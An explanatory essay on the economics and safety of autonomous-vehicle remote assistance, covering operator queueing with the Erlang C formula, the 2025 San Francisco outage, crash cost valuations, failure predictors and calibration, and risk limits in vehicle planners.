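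Waymo has far more vehicles per remote assistance agent. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Some of those vehicles will have been charging or parked, so mileage gives a better idea of the number on the road. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a working vehicle averages 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 vehicles were in use at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At an average of 10 miles an hour, there would have been 34 per agent.

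Waymo can exceed the limits that DGITM and the Coventry researchers describe because these agents don't watch the vehicles. The 70 also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 were free to answer questions from the road. On average, each hour of an agent's work supported about 340 miles of driving. At the French rate of 34 euros an hour, remote assistance would cost about 10 cents a mile. Waymo probably pays less, because about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

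The ratio of vehicles to operators can be higher still if vehicles rarely request help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) assumes one five-minute request for every 397 hours of driving, and estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all the driving in the United States. At that request rate, one operator who was never idle could serve more than 4,700 vehicles. However, the 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 record of disengagements, the occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode. Driverless vehicles may request advice far more often, and companies don't publish how often theirs do.

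### Why the price rises with the load

An average ratio conceals the busy periods. When every operator is occupied, the next vehicle has to wait, and the usual way to calculate the wait is the Erlang C formula, which telephone call centres use for staffing. Let $c$ be the number of operators, $\lambda$ the number of requests arriving per minute and $\mu$ the number that one operator can complete per minute. With $a = \lambda/\mu$, the probability that a request has to wait is

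$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the mean wait is

$$W = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}.$$

The denominator of $W$ is the team's spare capacity, and the wait grows rapidly as that capacity approaches zero. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that every vehicle waits until it is helped.

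With ten operators and requests that last one minute on average, 41 per cent of vehicles have to wait when 8 requests arrive a minute, and the mean wait over all requests is about 12 seconds. At 9.5 requests a minute, an increase of less than a fifth, 83 per cent have to wait and the mean wait is about 99 seconds, eight times as long.

Large teams keep vehicles waiting for less time than small ones, even when each operator is equally busy. When ten operators share 8 requests a minute, the mean wait is 12 seconds. A single operator who receives 0.8 requests a minute is just as busy, but the mean wait is four minutes. Splitting the ten operators into two groups of five, each qualified for half the requests, raises the mean wait from 12 to 33 seconds. Waymo sends each request only to an agent with the right certification, so its 70 agents probably handle a rush less well than 70 interchangeable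 agents would.

### The truck at the busiest hour

The wait for an operator directly affects the choice of autonomy level. At the truck, verified autonomy cost 2.50 dollars in total and passing unsupervised cost 5 dollars. The table adds 1 dollar for each minute of the mean wait.

| Requests per minute | Mean wait | Verified (dollars) | Unsupervised (dollars) | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
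| 8 | 12 seconds | 2.70 | 5.00 | Verified |
| 9.5 | 99 seconds | 4.15 | 5.00 | Verified |
| 9.7 | 3 minutes | 5.50 | 5.00 | Unsupervised |
| 9.9 | 9.6 minutes | 12.15 | 5.00 | Unsupervised |

At 9.7 requests a minute, waiting adds about 3 dollars to the cost of every kind of help. Supervision then costs 6 dollars and manual control 7.50, so passing unsupervised is the cheapest of the four levels. The vehicle stops requesting help because the operators are busy with other vehicles, even though the road and the vehicle's driving haven't changed. Its collision risk rises from 1 to 10 in 100,000.

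This behaviour keeps the queue from growing without limit. Suppose that 12 vehicles a minute meet such a truck, which is more than ten operators can serve. Once the wait reaches two and a half minutes, verification is no better than passing alone, and further vehicles stop requesting it. Requests settle at about 9.65 a minute, and the remaining fifth of the vehicles pass unsupervised. The average collision risk rises from 1 to about 2.8 in 100,000. Extra crowding then raises the risk instead of the wait, so a dispatcher who looks only at the queue will miss it.

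The calculation so far includes only the requesting vehicle's own wait, but each request also delays the vehicles behind it in the queue. This delay is the opportunity cost of an operator's time, and it can be calculated with the same formula. At 8 requests a minute, one more request adds about 1.9 minutes of waiting across the fleet, only 12 seconds of it for the requesting vehicle. At 9.5 requests a minute, it adds about 39 minutes, nearly all of it for other vehicles.

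A fleet operator who wants the lowest total cost should include that delay in the cost of asking for help. In the example with 12 vehicles a minute, only about 8.2 would then ask. They would wait about 15 seconds, and the fleet's total cost would fall by almost a third. But nearly a third of the vehicles would pass the truck without help, and the average collision risk would rise further, to about 3.9 in 100,000.

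### Keeping help available

One remedy is to keep operators in reserve. In the example with 9.7 requests a minute, an eleventh operator would cut the mean wait from three minutes to 28 seconds, and verification would again be the cheapest level. The vehicle time saved is worth about 24 dollars a minute, while the post costs about 57 euro cents a minute at DGITM's prices, so adding an operator near saturation saves far more than it costs. But the operator has to be at the desk before the rush begins, and sits idle for much of the rest of the day.

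*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) describes two ways to size the reserve for vehicles that need a person's supervision when they merge onto a highway. A fleet can staff for the busiest moment of the day, or it can choose an acceptable probability that supervision is unavailable and find the smallest team that achieves it. DGITM's model uses the second method, and the chosen probability largely determines whether automation pays. For ten shuttles with an hourly request rate of one, if the team may be fully occupied 1 per cent of the time, it needs two remote operators and two field operators, and the service costs the same as one with drivers. If the limit is 0.01 per cent, the team needs four remote and three field operators, and the service costs 28 per cent more.

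Operators can also answer the riskiest requests first. If requests arrive at 9.7 a minute and a fifth of them come from vehicles in dangerous positions, this cuts the average wait for those vehicles from 3 minutes to about 7 seconds and lengthens it for the others to about 3 minutes 40 seconds. More of the others will give up and proceed alone, but they are in less danger. The ranking has to be quick and roughly right. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a tool for this purpose that uses short data messages from the vehicles to identify those likely to need an operator's attention and to explain each situation. A vehicle that underestimates its own danger will wait longer than it would without the ranking, because its request is placed behind the urgent ones.

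A third approach forbids the vehicle to proceed alone, so it has to stop if it gets no answer. Several companies told the Senate office that their vehicles already do this. In the competence-aware system, the autonomy profile would exclude unsupervised autonomy for that manoeuvre. DGITM applies the idea to a whole fleet and suspends the service whenever every remote operator is busy. Stopping prevents the tenfold rise in collision risk at the truck, but it also removes the limit on the queue, because the vehicles keep waiting. If they wait in a traffic lane, they may cause the kind of obstruction that makes other vehicles ask for help.

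The operator can also reduce demand for human help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. It told the senator in its letter that, when necessary, it calls in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available works even when no more staff can be called in, but it takes time because vehicles already carrying passengers have to finish their trips.

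### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo vehicles stalled in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stalls mainly to requests for human help. The company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a vehicle may occasionally ask a person to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed responses added to the congestion.

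Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of failed traffic lights, which makes its queue a contributing factor. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials at a later city hearing heard that at least three Waymo vehicles had hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found vehicles in their path. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders, so they had trouble reaching the company when they needed a vehicle moved.

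Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", which fits the queueing account. Each vehicle requested confirmation as designed, but too many did so at once.

However, the Erlang C formula would not have predicted the backlog, because it assumes that requests are independent and these had a common cause. It also applies only while operators can keep up on average. Suppose ten operators can together handle 10 requests a minute but receive 15 a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows by 5 vehicles a minute and reaches 150, and the last vehicle to join waits 15 minutes. If the rate then drops to 8 a minute, the operators need another 75 minutes to clear the queue.

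Staffing for such a surge is expensive. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote operators for driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups. With groups of 500, the most extreme case, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needs at most one operator per vehicle. That is no more staff than if every taxi had a driver, but automation was supposed to avoid that expense. A national workforce sized for normal driving would also be too small in a large emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* considers one in which 147,000 vehicles request help at once, nearly eight times the number of operators it estimates for normal driving in the United States.

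Even with more operators, the streets might not have cleared quickly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving vehicles in a particular order, which an operator who handles each request separately cannot see. The disruption caused by one vehicle's wait then depends on which other vehicles are waiting.

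The outage also differs from the truck example in the kind of harm that overload caused. In the truck example, the least-cost planner responds to a long queue by going ahead alone and accepting more collision risk. In Waymo's account of the outage, vehicles were held up waiting for an answer, which delayed other road users. The company eventually paused the service, told vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

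Waymo has since begun adjusting how readily its vehicles ask for confirmation to suit the size of its fleet. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. An update gives every vehicle information about regional power failures so that it can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company also said it would improve its emergency procedures and train more first responders, but it did not mention hiring more agents.

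On the four-level scale, the update moves some crossings from something close to verified autonomy to unsupervised autonomy. If knowing about the outage makes the software's judgement more reliable, Waymo can save the agents' time without adding risk. If the update only makes vehicles less hesitant, the residual risk at each of those crossings goes up. Waymo's statement doesn't include the collision probabilities needed to tell which is the case, and one more outage would not settle it either. At the risks in the truck example, 7,000 crossings would average 0.07 collisions with a human check every time and 0.7 without any, so a day with no crashes would not be surprising in either case.

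## What an autonomous driving error costs, and how likely it is

Besides the price of help, a planner needs two numbers to compare levels of autonomy: $D$, the cost of a collision, and $p$, the probability of one if the vehicle acts alone. Government agencies publish figures for $D$, which vary with whose losses they count. Nobody publishes $p$ for a particular truck on a particular street, so the vehicle has to estimate it on the spot.

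### What a crash costs society

Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, added up the losses from US crashes in 2019 for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The crashes killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. Their economic cost was 340 billion dollars, including 115 billion for property damage, 106 billion for lost work (paid and at home), 36 billion for congestion and 31 billion for medical care. Most of the rest was insurance administration and legal costs.

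These sums leave out pain, disability and lost years of life. When Blincoe and colleagues put a value on those as well, the total rose to 1.37 trillion dollars. The difference is largest for the worst injuries:

| Outcome | Economic cost (dollars) | With lost quality of life (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged vehicle, nobody hurt | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Minor injury | 19,000 | 60,000 |
| Serious injury | 281,000 | 2.04 million |
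| Critical injury | 979,000 | 6.05 million |
| Death | 1.61 million | 11.26 million |

A planner that counted only medical bills would rank a death as less costly than a critical injury, because medical care averages 17,000 dollars for a person who dies and 363,000 dollars for a critically injured survivor.

Most of the value in the last column comes from the value of a statistical life, which the U.S. Department of Transportation defines by what people would pay for greater safety. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 14.2 million dollars, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life would be 14.2 million dollars. That is the current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. It appears in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical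 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page that took effect in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was 9.1 million dollars.

Economists infer such values from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs and the prices they pay for safety products. Blincoe and colleagues report estimates from a few million dollars to more than 30 million. The department advises analysts to test values 40 per cent above and below its own, which puts the total harm from crashes in 2019 between 869 billion and 1.76 trillion dollars.

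Injuries count as fractions of a statistical life. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, uses 0.3 per cent for a minor injury, 10.5 per cent for a serious one and 59.3 per cent for a critical one. These fractions are also disputable. For a serious injury in 2019, FMCSA's fraction gives 1.14 million dollars in lost quality of life, while Blincoe and colleagues, at another agency in the same department, arrive at 1.76 million.

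A planner needs a cost per collision, and one collision may hurt several people. FMCSA estimates that the average truck or bus crash costs about $49,000 if nobody is hurt, $331,000 if somebody is injured and $15.2 million if somebody dies, in 2023 prices. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* instead gives values per person for 2024, including $14.4 million for a death and $1.2 million for a disabling injury.

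### The parked truck with a higher loss

The 50,000 dollars assumed for a collision at the parked truck is close to FMCSA's figure for a crash without injury. But the vehicle passes the truck in the oncoming lane, where a mistake could mean a head-on collision. Suppose that 19 per cent of such collisions injure somebody, 2.6 per cent kill somebody and the rest only damage vehicles. At FMCSA's prices, the average loss is

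$$0.784 \times 49{,}000 + 0.19 \times 331{,}000 + 0.026 \times 15{,}200{,}000 \approx 500{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

Deaths account for almost four fifths of this estimate, although only 3 in 100 collisions are fatal. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of fatal collisions, which is also the hardest part to measure.

With a loss of 500,000 dollars, passing alone costs as much as passing with approval when

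$$500{,}000\,p = 2 + 50{,}000\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{2}{450{,}000} \approx 4.4 \text{ in a million.}$$

A tenfold rise in the loss lowers the break-even probability tenfold, from 4.4 to 0.44 in 100,000, so the vehicle has to be ten times as safe before it can pass without verification. At the original $p$ of 1 in 10,000, passing alone now costs 50 dollars, verification 7 and manual control 9. Manual control becomes the cheapest level when $p$ reaches 14 in 100,000, instead of 50 in 100,000.

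### What a crash costs the operator

A company that runs robotaxis doesn't pay all of this loss. According to Blincoe and colleagues, private insurers pay 54 per cent of the economic cost of crashes, victims 23 per cent and governments 9 per cent. The rest falls on others, such as motorists stuck in the resulting traffic.

Economists call a cost external if it falls on people other than those whose choices cause it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2024) guidance on benefit-cost analysis cites estimates that 10 per cent of crash costs are external for light vehicles and 17 per cent for large trucks. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that people not directly involved in crashes pay a much larger share of the economic costs, three quarters. Insurance explains part of the gap, because motorists fund insurers' payments through their premiums.

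Neither estimate applies to a driverless fleet. A person who passes a truck carelessly risks his or her own life, whereas a company risks the money that courts, insurers and regulators would make it pay.

That amount may be too small or surprisingly large. Suppose the operator's insurance covers everything above the first 10,000 dollars of a claim, and the operator ignores any later rise in its premium. A planner that counts only that 10,000 dollars will treat passing alone as the cheapest level until $p$ exceeds 22 in 100,000.

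A collision can also lead a regulator to suspend the operator's permit. For a fleet of 500 robotaxis that each earn 200 dollars a day after running costs, a 30-day suspension would cost the operator 3 million dollars. If one collision in 20 leads to such a suspension, this adds an average of 150,000 dollars to the private loss from each collision, bringing the total to 160,000. A recall would add the cost of correcting the software in every vehicle.

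The table compares these losses at the truck, with $p$ at 10 in 100,000.

| What the planner counts | Loss per collision (dollars) | Break-even $p$, per 100,000 | Passing alone (dollars) | With approval (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured part of a claim | 10,000 | 22 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Crash without injury | 50,000 | 4.4 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Uninsured part and suspension | 160,000 | 1.4 | 16.00 | 3.60 |
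| Social cost, with injuries and deaths | 500,000 | 0.44 | 50.00 | 7.00 |

In the first row, the vehicle passes on its own, which saves the operator 1.10 dollars but raises the cost to society by 43 dollars. The threat of suspension corrects most of this gap, but unevenly, because the operator's loss grows with the size of its fleet and the harm to the victims does not. Using the social cost would include everyone's losses in the planner's calculation, though people may still object to trading other people's risk for money.

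### How a vehicle estimates its chance of error

The planner's domain model needs a value for $p$. One way to get it is to split it in two:

$$p = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{error}).$$

If the software misses an oncoming car once in 1,000 passes, and one in ten of those misses leads to a collision, $p$ is 1 in 10,000. Most of the research concerns how often the software makes such errors.

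A simple approach is to measure the software's uncertainty by training several copies of a neural network from different starting points and comparing their outputs. If four copies classify the oncoming lane as clear and the fifth detects a cyclist, the disagreement is a reason for the vehicle to request help. But all the copies are trained on the same data, so if that data contains no cyclists at dusk, all five may miss one and show no disagreement.

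Another approach trains a second model on recorded successes and failures to predict when the first will fail. This is called introspective perception when the first model is the perception software. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this work from early methods, which predicted perception failures from sensor data or learned features, to later ones that estimate the size of the error from the network's internal state. Such a model can predict a failure from a blurred or backlit image, even when the perception software's own confidence is high.

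*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors* applies the idea to online maps, which are the lane lines and road edges that a vehicle's software draws as it drives. Earlier methods attached an uncertainty to each point of the map or generated a range of plausible maps. The paper's method predicts failure separately for every frame, so the vehicle can reject one doubtful map and keep using the others.

The paper then applies a stricter test to the planner, checking whether the network's internal state still helps predict planning failures when the predictor already has the vehicle's motion and planned path. This control matters because failures may be more common at high speed or on sharp turns, so a monitor could score well just by recognising fast driving, which the speedometer already measures. The paper also cites an argument that monitors should look for errors that affect the planner. Misplacing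 a kerb on the far side of the street hardly matters for the truck, but missing a car in the oncoming lane does.

Other monitors predict where a command will lead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests one that rejects any command that would take the vehicle to a state from which it could no longer drive safely and complete its route. The simulated faults made the planner approach a required checkpoint late, take an inefficient route to it or bypass it. The tests varied the traffic density, the checkpoint layout and when the fault began, and in some runs the planner partly recovered. The monitor increased mission success, the study's metric, in every layout and fault condition, compared with both the faulty planner alone and monitors that checked only for immediate driving danger.

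This is evidence that a monitor can cope with variations its designers didn't script individually. But the faults came from a list the researchers had written, so the test is weaker evidence that a monitor can cope with kinds of fault nobody had thought of. Mission success also differs from collision probability, because a vehicle can fail its mission by skipping a checkpoint while driving safely.

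At the truck, the planner needs separate probabilities for stopping, edging out and going. A monitor that judges only the current scene cannot supply them, because the scene is the same for all three. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots in general. It trains a detector on successful and failed attempts at a task, then trains a second model to predict the detector's output after a proposed action, so the robot can be warned before it acts. The paper reports a good balance between accurate and early warnings, both in simulations and with real robots. Such a warning would give a car behind the truck time to ask for approval before pulling out.

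### What a failure predictor is worth

A predictor that separates easy passes from hard ones can save money without adding risk. Suppose nine passes in ten carry a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, the tenth carries a risk of 91 in 100,000, and a collision again costs 50,000 dollars. The average risk is 10 in 100,000. A vehicle that cannot distinguish easy passes from hard ones should use this average, so it requests approval for every pass, at a cost of 2.50 dollars each time.

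With a perfect predictor, the vehicle passes on its own in the nine easy cases, at an expected cost of $0.50 each. In the hard case, it hands over to a human driver, which costs $4.50. The average cost falls to $0.90, and the collision risk stays at 1 in 100,000.

A predictor that misses half of the hard passes is worse than no predictor if the planner still relies on it. Each missed pass costs an expected $45.50. The average cost rises to $2.95 and the collision risk to 5.5 in 100,000.

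A planner that knows how often its predictor misses can avoid this. Among the passes without a warning, the true risk is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 91}{0.95} \approx 5.7 \text{ in 100,000.}$$

This is above the break-even value of 4.4, so the vehicle should still ask for approval when there is no warning, and hand over when there is one. Its average cost is then 2.40 dollars, only 10 cents less than without a predictor. In this example, passing alone when there is no warning saves money only if the predictor catches more than about 64 per cent of the hard passes.

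### Calibration

The example separates two qualities of a predictor. It may be good at ranking situations from safe to dangerous, and it may also attach the right probability to each. The second quality is calibration. If $\hat p$ is the vehicle's estimate, the vehicle is well calibrated when

$$P(\text{collision} \mid \hat p = x) = x$$

for every value $x$. Out of all the passes to which it assigns a risk of 1 in 1,000, one in 1,000 should end in a collision. A predictor whose estimates are all ten times too low ranks situations perfectly and is badly calibrated. Researchers who only need to know which frames look worst can live with that, but a planner that compares $\hat p$ with a price cannot.

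Suppose the vehicle estimates $p$ at 4 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000. It calculates an expected cost of 2.00 dollars for passing alone and 2.20 dollars for verification, so it passes alone to save 20 cents. The true expected costs are 5.00 dollars for passing alone and 2.50 dollars for verification. The vehicle's choice therefore adds 2.50 dollars in expected cost and makes a collision ten times as likely as it would be with verification.

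The opposite mistake, asking for approval unnecessarily, costs much less. If the vehicle estimates 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 4 in 100,000, it asks for approval and pays 2.20 dollars when passing alone would have cost 2.00, a loss of 20 cents. Passing alone when the vehicle should have asked loses $45{,}000\,p - 2$ dollars, which grows with the true $p$, while asking when it should have passed alone loses $2 - 45{,}000\,p$ dollars, which can never exceed the 2-dollar price of the request. If a collision costs 500,000 dollars and the true $p$ is 1 in 10,000, passing alone loses 43 dollars, but the most an unnecessary request can lose is still 2 dollars.

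Engineers can often correct a miscalibrated predictor by comparing its estimates with outcomes in data it was not trained on, then adjusting the estimates to match. The correction holds for conditions like those in the data. A predictor adjusted on clear days may still be just as overconfident in fog, when accurate estimates are especially important.

Some systems therefore check separately whether a scene resembles the training data. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors* describes REDOUBT, which combines this check with a measure of the planner's uncertainty. An unfamiliar scene may still be harmless, so an alarm from such a system does not give a value for $p$. Because missing a real error can do much more harm than asking for help unnecessarily, it makes sense for the vehicle to respond to an alarm by asking for help if someone is free to answer.

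### Why rare events resist estimation

Calibration is hard to check because collisions at the truck are rare. Suppose a vehicle makes 10,000 passes and estimates the risk of a collision on each at 4 in 100,000. If the estimate is right, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the passes ends in a collision. If the true risk is 10 in 100,000, the chance is still 37 per cent. A clean record over 10,000 passes is therefore weak evidence that the risk is 4 in 100,000 rather than 10.

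The problem is worse for deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The simplest case is a fleet with no fatal crashes at all. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $R$ per mile, the probability of none in $M$ miles is $e^{-RM}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is below $R$, the fleet must drive far enough that a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely at that rate:

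$$e^{-RM} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \approx \frac{3}{R}.$$

The United States had 1.11 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2019, according to Blincoe and colleagues. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

Other goals require more driving. Measuring a fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.7 billion miles at the human rate. If the vehicles are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it takes about 4.9 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating that they are safer at all. If they are only 3 per cent safer, it takes about 260 billion. Kalra and Paddock likewise concluded that the required distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

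They added that the fleets of 2016 would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, too long to prove safety before release. Fleets have since grown. At the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February 2026, driving 270 million miles would take less than 16 months, but 8.7 billion would still take about 42 years. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles' risk stays constant, but whenever engineers change the software, the earlier miles become weaker evidence about the new version.

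Collisions are far more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles of driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about one million miles would be enough. He argued that crashes might be the more important measure, because seat belts and air bags will continue to prevent deaths in driverless cars. Paddock was more pessimistic, saying in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

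Both have a point. At the human rate, 10 million miles would produce about 0.1 deaths, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence about fatal crashes. For all crashes, Bishop's figure is about right. Blincoe and colleagues' counts imply roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, or more than four if unreported ones are included. By the same formula, a clean record would have to cover 1.5 million miles for the first rate or 0.7 million for the second. The choice of baseline matters because drivers do not report 60 per cent of damage-only crashes to the police, whereas a robotaxi company may log every scrape.

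Bishop assumes that driverless cars' crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. In 2019, about one crash in 420 was fatal. A vehicle that avoids small bumps in car parks but sometimes fails to brake at speed could crash less often but kill more people. Seat belts and air bags also don't protect pedestrians.

### Why a fleet average does not settle one manoeuvre

The planner could not work out $p$ from the whole fleet's crash rate, even if that rate were known exactly. Suppose that a fleet has two crashes per million miles and passes a parked truck once every 1,000 miles, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash each time. Passing parked trucks then causes 0.1 crashes per million miles, a twentieth of the total. If a software update triples the risk of the manoeuvre, the fleet's crash rate rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 per million miles, and an analyst could easily attribute that rise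 to chance or a wet month.

The evidence has to come from vehicles performing the manoeuvre. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below the break-even value of 4.4 in 100,000, the fleet needs about 67,000 passes without a collision, or 67 million miles of driving at one pass per 1,000 miles. A larger loss lowers the break-even value and so requires more driving. With a loss of 500,000 dollars, the fleet needs 674,000 passes, or 674 million miles. Estimating $p$ separately for day and night, or for wet and dry conditions, makes each estimate more relevant but leaves fewer passes to support it.

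Near misses are more frequent than collisions and can help estimate the collision rate, as can simulation, but both need converting to real collisions. If one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, 50 near misses count as half a collision. That ratio has to come from real collisions, though, and it may differ between a blocked lane and an open junction. Simulated collision rates need converting because they depend on how realistically the simulation reproduces oncoming drivers and the vehicle's own sensor errors.

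The planner's own choices also affect the record. If the vehicle asks for approval at every hard pass, the record shows the residual risk $r$. The planner needs $p$, but the refused passes that would reveal most about it never took place. A fleet with one collision in 100,000 approved passes could have a $p$ of 10 in 100,000, if the helpers stopped nine collisions in ten, or 1 in 100,000, if they stopped none. The vehicle should keep asking in the first case, but in the second the requests waste money.

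## Safety margins: a price on risk or a limit on it

Suppose a fleet has enough evidence to estimate the risk of a collision when passing the parked truck alone at 4 in 100,000. At the original cost of $50,000 per collision, a least-cost planner passes alone to save 20 cents, as in the calibration example.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the planner treats risk. It can give risk a price and add it to the other costs, as in the examples so far. It can keep risk within a limit, however much it would save by exceeding it. Or it can rank safety strictly above cost and compare costs only between equally safe options.

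### The parked truck under a limit

The safety margin is the difference between a choice's risk and the highest risk allowed. In the table, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per manoeuvre, the same as a human driver's risk in this example.

| Level | Total cost (dollars) | Residual risk, per 100,000 | Margin, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 2.00 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Verified | 2.20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
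| Supervised | 2.40 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Manual | 4.50 | 1.0 | 0 |

The limit rules out unsupervised autonomy, leaving verified autonomy as the cheapest acceptable level. It costs 20 cents more than passing alone and reduces the collision risk to 4 in a million.

### The price that a limit implies

A planner without a limit would also ask for approval if a collision cost enough. Verification costs 2 dollars and lowers the risk by 3.6 in 100,000, so it is worth its price when

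$$D > \frac{2}{3.6/100{,}000} \approx 55{,}600 \text{ dollars.}$$

At this truck, then, the limit has the same effect as raising the cost of a collision from 50,000 dollars to just over 55,600.

The match holds only for this risk and this price of help. If the risk of passing alone were 2 in 100,000, the limit would still forbid it, but a planner without a limit would make the same choice only if a collision were assigned a cost of at least about 111,000 dollars. For a risk just above 1 in 100,000, that cost would have to be about 222,000 dollars. The same limit therefore implies a different collision cost in each situation.

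A limit on risk also still applies when help becomes expensive. Suppose the fleet operator drops the limit and prices a collision at 60,000 dollars. Passing alone then costs 2.40 dollars and passing with approval costs 2.24, so the vehicle requests approval. If it has to wait 12 seconds for an answer, at 1 dollar a minute, approval costs 2.44 dollars and the vehicle passes alone. Under the limit, it would request approval even if the wait were three minutes, which would be the cheaper choice only if a collision were priced at about 139,000 dollars or more.

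The two designs also differ in how they treat uncertainty about $p$. Suppose engineers have tested one street thoroughly and know that $p$ is 0.8 in 100,000. On another street, they think there is a 90 per cent chance that $p$ is 0.2 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 6.2 in 100,000, which also averages 0.8. Expected cost depends only on the average, so a least-cost planner passes alone on both streets. A limit that must hold with 95 per cent confidence allows this only on the tested street.

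*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar driving policy, which widens its safety margins when uncertainty is high and narrows them as confidence grows. If its model predicts that an action would exceed a risk threshold, the vehicle changes the action or makes a new plan.

### The autonomy profile as a limit

The competence-aware system combines a price with a limit, because its planner minimises cost only over the levels in the autonomy profile.

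The profile contains no probabilities, so to enforce a limit of 1 in 100,000, engineers must work out where unsupervised passing would exceed it and remove that level from those entries. The result depends on how much detail the vehicle's states record. Suppose nine passes in ten are in daylight, at a risk of 0.5 in 100,000, and the tenth is at dusk, at a risk of 5 in 100,000. If the states don't record the light, one entry covers both. The average risk is 0.95 in 100,000, so the engineers may permit unsupervised passing even though passes at dusk carry five times the allowed risk.

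In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues distinguish hard limits, which stay fixed while the system is in use, from tentative ones, which the system may later ask a person to lift. They also describe a case in which no profile is needed because the system can predict exactly how the person will respond, and the person always overrides an action that would break a hard limit. The planner can then consider every level, and keeping the vehicle safe becomes the operator's job instead of the designers'.

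They add that the model could use a strict ordering or an explicit constraint instead of a weighted total, with some changes. But they proved its properties only for the weighted total and would have to check them again for the other designs.

### Limits on average risk

A constrained Markov decision process puts a numerical limit into the planning problem itself. It keeps separate accounts for driving costs and for safety, and the planner looks for the cheapest policy that stays within a safety budget $d$:

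$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $C$ is the ordinary cost of an action and $c$ is its safety cost. According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the safety cost can be a physical quantity or an indicator of whether something is safe. If $c$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the trip ends when the vehicle collides, the expected total safety cost of a trip is the probability of a collision on that trip.

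*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also allows a safety cost to be infinite. An autonomy profile is then a special case in which every forbidden level has an infinite safety cost, so no policy that uses a forbidden level can stay within the budget.

*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a constrained process for highway driving. The vehicle maximises a reward for qualities such as efficiency and comfort, while keeping safety violations such as collisions and lane departures within a limit. A single limit on both kinds of violation lets the planner accept more of one in return for less of the other. If a lane departure counts as 1 and a collision as 100, a lane departure that is sure to happen counts as much towards the limit as a 1 per cent chance of a collision.

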